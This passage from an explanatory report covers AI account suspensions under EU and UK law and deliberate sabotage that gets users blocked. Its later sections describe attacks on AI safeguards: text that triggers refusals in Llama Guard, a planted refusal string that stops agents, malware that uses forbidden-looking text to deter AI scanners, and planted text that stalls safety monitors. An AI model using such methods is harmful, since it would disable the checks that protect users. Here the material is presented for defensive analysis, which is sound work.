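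The change met resistance in the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate such proposals. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise draft in February 2026 (Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026)). That draft appears to have dropped the rewriting of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the change. Negotiations on the separate AI half of the package moved faster and reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In late August the change to Article 22 was still a proposal, so the existing text applied.

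The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make most significant decisions by software alone, even if none of the three exceptions applies. A company must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The stricter rules remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a British court could still treat a review like Uber's as symbolic. But UK law now generally allows companies to act first and review afterwards, which needs a special justification in the EU.

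### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services treat their users' content and accounts. A service's duties depend on its type. A hosting service, such as a cloud storage company, stores information that users give it. An online platform, such as YouTube, is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public.

| Duty | All hosting services | Online platforms only |
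|---|---|---|
| Describe in the terms how the company moderates content, including any use of algorithms | Yes | |
| Give the user reasons for a suspension | Yes | |
| Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Yes | |
| Warn users before suspending them for frequently posting clearly illegal content | | Yes |
| Run a free complaints system in which software doesn't decide alone | | Yes |
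| Cooperate with independent bodies that settle disputes | | Yes |

Online platforms have the duties in both columns, although small firms are exempt from most of those in the second.

The company must give the user its reasons by the time the suspension starts. It must state the facts, the rule the user broke, whether software detected the problem or made the decision, and how to challenge the decision. Belo's email, which named no specific violation, would have fallen well short of these requirements. A company doesn't have to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

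The duty to warn applies only when a platform suspends someone for frequently posting clearly illegal material, not to every breach of the company's own rules. Users have at least six months to complain, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. Meta's practice of closing appeals within minutes would be hard to reconcile with the supervision requirement if no person was involved.

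The DSA's application to chatbots is less clear. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with extra duties, such as assessing the service's risks to fundamental rights. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the status of the chat function remains open. They note that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search are only some of its users, and they see a case for including the chat function in the risk assessment as a "related system".

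ChatGPT's designation as a search engine changes little for someone whose account OpenAI has suspended, because the DSA's duties to give reasons and handle complaints depend on whether a service is a host or a platform, and being a search engine doesn't make it either. The GPT Store, where users can publish customised versions of the chatbot, and OpenAI's forums are closer to those categories. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists hiding customised chatbots and removing forum posts among the company's penalties. A user who loses something they published has a stronger claim to a complaint process under the DSA than one who loses private chats.

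Anthropic says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, but its overview doesn't list them. Search is probably one, because the overview describes how Anthropic and an outside search provider block illegal web addresses.

### A two-day hold on an AI account

Suppose Ana, a freelance translator in Lisbon, earns €150 a day with the help of a paid AI account. On Monday morning she is translating a manual on computer security when a monitor flags her account for possible hacking and puts it on hold. On Wednesday morning a reviewer reads her conversations and confirms the hold.

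The company's lawyers would argue that there was only one decision, which a person made on Wednesday. Ana's lawyers would argue that she lost access on Monday, before anyone had reviewed her case. The Dutch fine supports Ana's argument because the authority treated a temporary suspension as a decision in its own right, but Uber's appeal could change that.

They would also disagree about whether losing access for two days is a significant effect. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court thought that Uber's temporary blocks had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22, but in 2026 the regulator gave more weight to the lost income. Ana lost €300 of work and may have missed a deadline. A student who spent two days without help on an essay would have a much weaker case.

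If the effect is significant, the company would probably rely on the contract exception. It could say that with millions of users, it can't wait for a person to review a case before it stops an attack. Ana could answer that the company didn't need to lock her out, because it could have blocked the suspicious replies or moved her to a weaker model until Wednesday. On the strict reading of "necessary", the company's argument fails if a milder option would have worked nearly as well. The company would have a much stronger argument if the monitor had detected her account copying a stranger's database.

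Even if the exception applies, Wednesday's review may not be enough. The reviewer saw the evidence and could presumably have lifted the hold, but never heard from Ana. The company would still have to let her explain and contest the decision. Emailing her on Monday to ask what she was working on would have given the reviewer better evidence and helped the company prove that the review was real, as the interview did for Uber.

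If the company was acting as a hosting service, the DSA required it to give Ana reasons on Monday, without waiting for the review. Her lawyers would point out that it stores her conversations for her. The company's lawyers would say that its main business is generating answers, which isn't storage. Because her chats are private, the DSA's duties for online platforms probably don't apply, including the duty to provide a complaints system with human staff. If the monitor had held her account over a suspicious payment instead of something she wrote, the company might not have had to give her reasons under the DSA either, since that duty covers restrictions based on a user's content.

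If Ana lived in London, the company could lawfully have imposed the hold on Monday without showing it was necessary for the contract, as long as it told her and offered her a human review. If the account belonged to a translation agency in Lisbon, the agency couldn't use Article 22, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. The agency could still ask for reasons under the DSA, which also covers business users.

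## Getting someone else blocked or banned on purpose

A monitor can flag someone like Ana by mistake, but another person can also trigger the flag deliberately. If software penalises an account whenever certain signs appear, anyone who can produce those signs can get the owner penalised. Websites had this problem with passwords long before AI companies faced it.

### An account locked by a stranger

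Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, because a thief may be guessing. A stranger who knows only the username can therefore lock out the owner. MITRE's *CWE-645*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of eBay, which showed the highest bidder's username. In the final minutes of an auction, a rival could enter three wrong passwords under that name, make a higher bid, and win while the other bidder was locked out. MITRE's *CAPEC-2* notes that this kind of attack exploits the security feature itself. The weakness still turns up in new products. GCVE, a database of vulnerabilities, has a July 2025 record of Mitsubishi Electric equipment that anyone could lock remotely by entering wrong passwords.

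According to OWASP, a group that publishes advice on web security, sites typically allow 5 to 10 failed attempts before locking an account. If each lock lasts 15 minutes, a limit of ten gives a thief 40 guesses an hour, and a saboteur has to enter 40 wrong passwords an hour to keep the owner out. A limit of five cuts both numbers to 20. Lowering the limit makes theft harder and sabotage easier by the same amount, because the software locks the account whatever the reason for the wrong passwords.

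MITRE suggests considering the computer's internet address as well as the username, so that the site can block the stranger's computer while the owner logs in from their own. However, a thief who controls a thousand computers gets a new set of guesses from each. MITRE also suggests making the user's computer solve a puzzle, which would delay the owner slightly but greatly slow someone making a million guesses. A company can also exempt its most important accounts from locking. Extreme Networks' *Denial of service implications* describes this option for administrators but acknowledges that password guessers may then target those accounts.

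### Instagram bans for sale

On social networks, saboteurs can get someone banned with false reports instead of locking them out with wrong passwords. Motherboard's *Scammer Service Will Ban Anyone From Instagram for $60* describes people selling these bans in 2021. One seller charged $60, and another charged €5 to €30, depending on how many followers the target had. Sellers posed as the target and reported the real owner as the impostor, or falsely reported the target under Instagram's rules on suicide and self-harm. Some victims then received an offer to restore the account for $3,500 to $4,000. One victim noticed that the accounts behind the attack and the account making the offer followed each other.

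In March 2023, ProPublica investigated a seller known as OBN, who wrote that he had made about $300,000 from getting accounts banned and unbanned. More than half a dozen people, with over 45 million followers between them, said they lost their accounts soon after he threatened to report them. One was Kristian Murphy, a music manager who earned $15,000 to $20,000 a month from his account. Meta restored it, but he later lost it again.

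People who sell account bans have good reason to exaggerate what they can do. Meta told ProPublica that OBN had some short-term success but mostly took money by falsely claiming he could ban and restore accounts. The company removed dozens of accounts linked to him and sent a cease-and-desist letter to a man ProPublica had connected with the scheme.

Meta's lawsuit against another seller, Idriss Qibaa, is better evidence that false reports can work. 404 Media's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage* describes Meta's allegation that Instagram disabled accounts the same day Qibaa submitted false reports about them. Instagram also restored some of them that day. Lawyer Monthly reports that Qibaa pleaded guilty to extortion, money laundering, stalking and threats in the criminal case.

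False reports may also harm an account without getting it banned. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* cites an online marketing professional who said that, according to a Facebook representative, the company could show posts from frequently reported accounts to fewer people. The account's owner might never find out and so be unable to appeal.

A platform can protect people by giving less weight to coordinated reports. Suppose 1% of accounts break a rule, and a rule-breaker is five times as likely to attract a report as an innocent user. Four reports from unconnected people raise the probability of a violation to 86%. If one person sent all four, they should count as one report, which raises the probability to only about 5%.

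Honest reports can look coordinated too. If a news programme mentions a violent video, thousands of viewers may report it within an hour. The platform could use those reports to move the video to the front of the review queue without counting them all towards a ban. If someone claims to be impersonated, the platform could ask both account holders to prove who they are before closing either account, although this might give a real impostor another day to cheat people.

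Fast, free appeals would also help, because victims would have no reason to pay $3,500 to recover an account that Instagram would restore the same day. Meta has given more users access to human support, but in 2023 it also began selling that access as part of account verification. Victims who buy it are paying Meta to fix a problem that its reporting system helped cause.

### Text that sets off a safeguard

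In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested a similar attack on language models. The attacker adds a short piece of text to everything the victim sends, so that the safeguard rejects harmless requests. The attacker can do this without breaking into the AI company, but must change the standard instructions stored in the victim's software, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in it or tricking the victim into installing a corrupted template.

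The researchers tried this on three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's freely available safety classifier, and on several chatbots. These are some of their results when the added text came at the end of the request:

| Safeguard | What the attacker could study | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | The model's internal workings | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only its replies | 85.1% |
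| GPT-3.5 | Only its replies | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Only its replies | 15.5% |

About 30 characters of ordinary English words were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block 97% of requests. That version was also easier to trigger than the first Llama Guard, perhaps because its developers had focused on catching harmful requests. The two defences that the researchers tested against the attack on open models made the safeguards much less accurate. The safeguards then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

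Someone who can change files on a victim's computer can usually do worse things than get requests refused, so an attacker would choose this attack mainly because the victim may not notice it. The models are also two years old, and text that worked on Llama Guard 3 got only 0.7% of requests blocked on GPT-4o.

Later research suggests that an attacker may not need access to the victim's computer and may only have to write something that the model will read. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training teaches models to refuse innocent phrases that happened to appear in harmful training examples. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) report in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that harmful passages among the documents a model had looked up could make it refuse a harmless question.

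### Web pages and files that stop an agent

Anthropic published a test text that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Anyone could copy the text into a web page. Aphyr, a blogger tired of AI-written spam, put it on every page of a blog to stop Claude from reading them.

Other people used the refusal string against a particular agent. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on the blog of an AI agent built on Claude, describes how someone left the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Every session that read the page ended, and finding the cause took twelve hours. Gizmodo, however, reported that the "killswitch" hadn't worked. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, says Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026. Until then, software that re-sent the whole conversation with each request could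 keep failing long after the agent had left the page.

According to the agent's blog, the logs showed usage-policy violations rather than errors, which misdirected the investigation. If a provider counted such violations towards a ban, a stranger could get an account banned by editing a page that the account's agent visits. There is no report of this happening.

To stop people from getting others banned, a provider should count against an account only what the account holder demonstrably did. The provider's monitor could keep the user's instructions separate from text that the agent fetched. If fetched text leads the model towards a dangerous reply, the provider should block the reply but not treat the text as evidence against the user. However, a malicious user could put their own instructions on a web page and send the agent to read them. The provider would then need other evidence, such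 as the user sending the agent back to the same page after each block.

Criminals have also tried to stop AI models from examining their software. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes malware that began with text made to look like forbidden material about weapons. Cohen's team at the security company JFrog gave the file to several models. Claude's safeguards stopped the analysis however the team submitted the file, while Gemini's stopped it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run version of Qwen all identified the malware.

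An AI model's refusal to analyze a file is dangerous if the scanning software treats it as a clean result. Cohen recommends sending the file to other tools or to a person instead, and Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, notes that conventional detection methods still work. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, advises isolating tasks so that one refusal can't stop a whole batch. Sending every refusal to a person would let attackers waste reviewers' time, though. If someone planted text that triggers refusals in 1,000 harmless files, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours, so conventional tools should check refused files first.

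An attacker can also stop an agent without causing a refusal. Some agents wait for a safety model to approve each step. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text in web pages and files that made such models reason for longer, typically producing 13 to 63 times as much text as usual. In one test, a single check took more than twelve minutes, and other agents sharing the same safety model had to wait about two minutes. In a test with a coding agent, text planted in a project's documentation raised the time spent on safety checks for one task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes and caused false warnings about harmless actions.

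The commercial models in these tests were small or old, so the delays may differ with today's best models. But Zhou and colleagues warn that more capable models can reason for longer, because they follow the planted text more closely.

A time limit on the safety model would stop its endless reasoning but leave the agent's step unchecked. Letting the agent continue could help an attacker get something dangerous past the check, while stopping it would give a saboteur what they wanted. The software could decide based on the step, for example by letting the agent read a public web page but not make a payment. Giving each customer a separate safety model would keep one poisoned file from delaying everyone else, but would leave some computing power idle.

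### One visitor or one stolen key

A shop with a public chatbot may send every visitor's message to an AI provider under the shop's own account. A hostile visitor could ask for help with hacking until the provider's monitor flagged that account. If the shop doesn't send user identifiers, OpenAI may then suspend the entire account. It might take a visitor only an hour to cause a suspension like the one in the earlier example, which cost a business's users $175,000.

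No public report appears to show anyone deliberately getting someone else blocked or banned. The block that Alvarez complained about comes closest, but the medical students using that service did not mean to cause it. No one has reported that an outsider caused Belo's suspension. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the attack is rare, because a business that receives a vague suspension email may never learn that a visitor caused the suspension.

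Anthropic says that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and the activist in the espionage section ran a campaign on stolen API keys. These thieves wanted to use the model, not to get the owners suspended. Someone who wanted an owner suspended could also misuse a stolen key, and would have no reason to hide the misuse.

User identifiers would limit the damage, but they work less well on a public website where visitors aren't logged in. OpenAI suggests sending a session ID for these visitors. A visitor who keeps starting new sessions may look like many different people, so OpenAI may still suspend the shop's whole account.

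The shop could require visitors to log in, but it might lose customers. If this cost it $2,000 of profit a month and a week's suspension would cost it $20,000, the login would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than one suspension every ten months. Limiting how many messages each visitor can send would probably cost less.

The provider can also limit how much one visitor's behaviour counts. Its software could suspend a whole organisation only when suspicious requests make up at least a fifth of the organisation's traffic. If the shop's real customers sent 10,000 messages a day, a saboteur would have to send 2,500, which would be much easier to notice. A criminal could hide among a large company's normal traffic, so the provider would still need to block dangerous requests one at a time and have a person review what remains.

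A business can protect against stolen keys by restricting the internet addresses from which a key works. OpenAI tells customers to set up a list of allowed addresses before they use GPT-6 Cyber. A thief at another address then can't use the key to misuse the model or to frame the key's owner. But the business has to keep the list up to date, or it may lock out its own staff when they work from somewhere new.

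### The price of a lower threshold

When an AI company lowers its threshold for suspending accounts, it becomes easier to get someone else suspended, just as allowing fewer wrong passwords makes it easier to lock someone out of a website. Suppose the company suspends accounts after three suspicious requests instead of ten, and this stops another 200 abusers a year who would each have done $500 of damage. That prevents $100,000 of harm, but a saboteur can now get a business suspended with three requests. If this leads to 30 more successful attacks a year, each costing a business $5,000, the lower threshold does $50,000 more harm than good. Tests on ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal this, because saboteurs may not start until they learn how easy the attack has become.

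Saboteurs can also choose victims who have a lot to lose and strike when it will hurt them most, as the eBay bidder did. The monitor in the first worked example produced 900 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, and each wrongful hold cost $50. If saboteurs add 1,000 false flags against businesses that would each lose $5,000, the average cost of a wrongful hold rises to $500. Holding every flagged account is then worthwhile only if each malicious account would do more than about $6,100 of damage before review, up from $556. A company that tracked only precision would hardly notice the change, because precision falls only from 8.3% to 7.6%.

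A low threshold is safest when it triggers a mild action, such as blocking one reply. Before suspending an account, the company should look for signs that an outsider can't easily produce, such as misuse from the owner's usual computer. It could also ask the owner to confirm suspicious activity, but a saboteur could trigger many of these requests in one night, and a tired owner may approve one that gives an attacker access.
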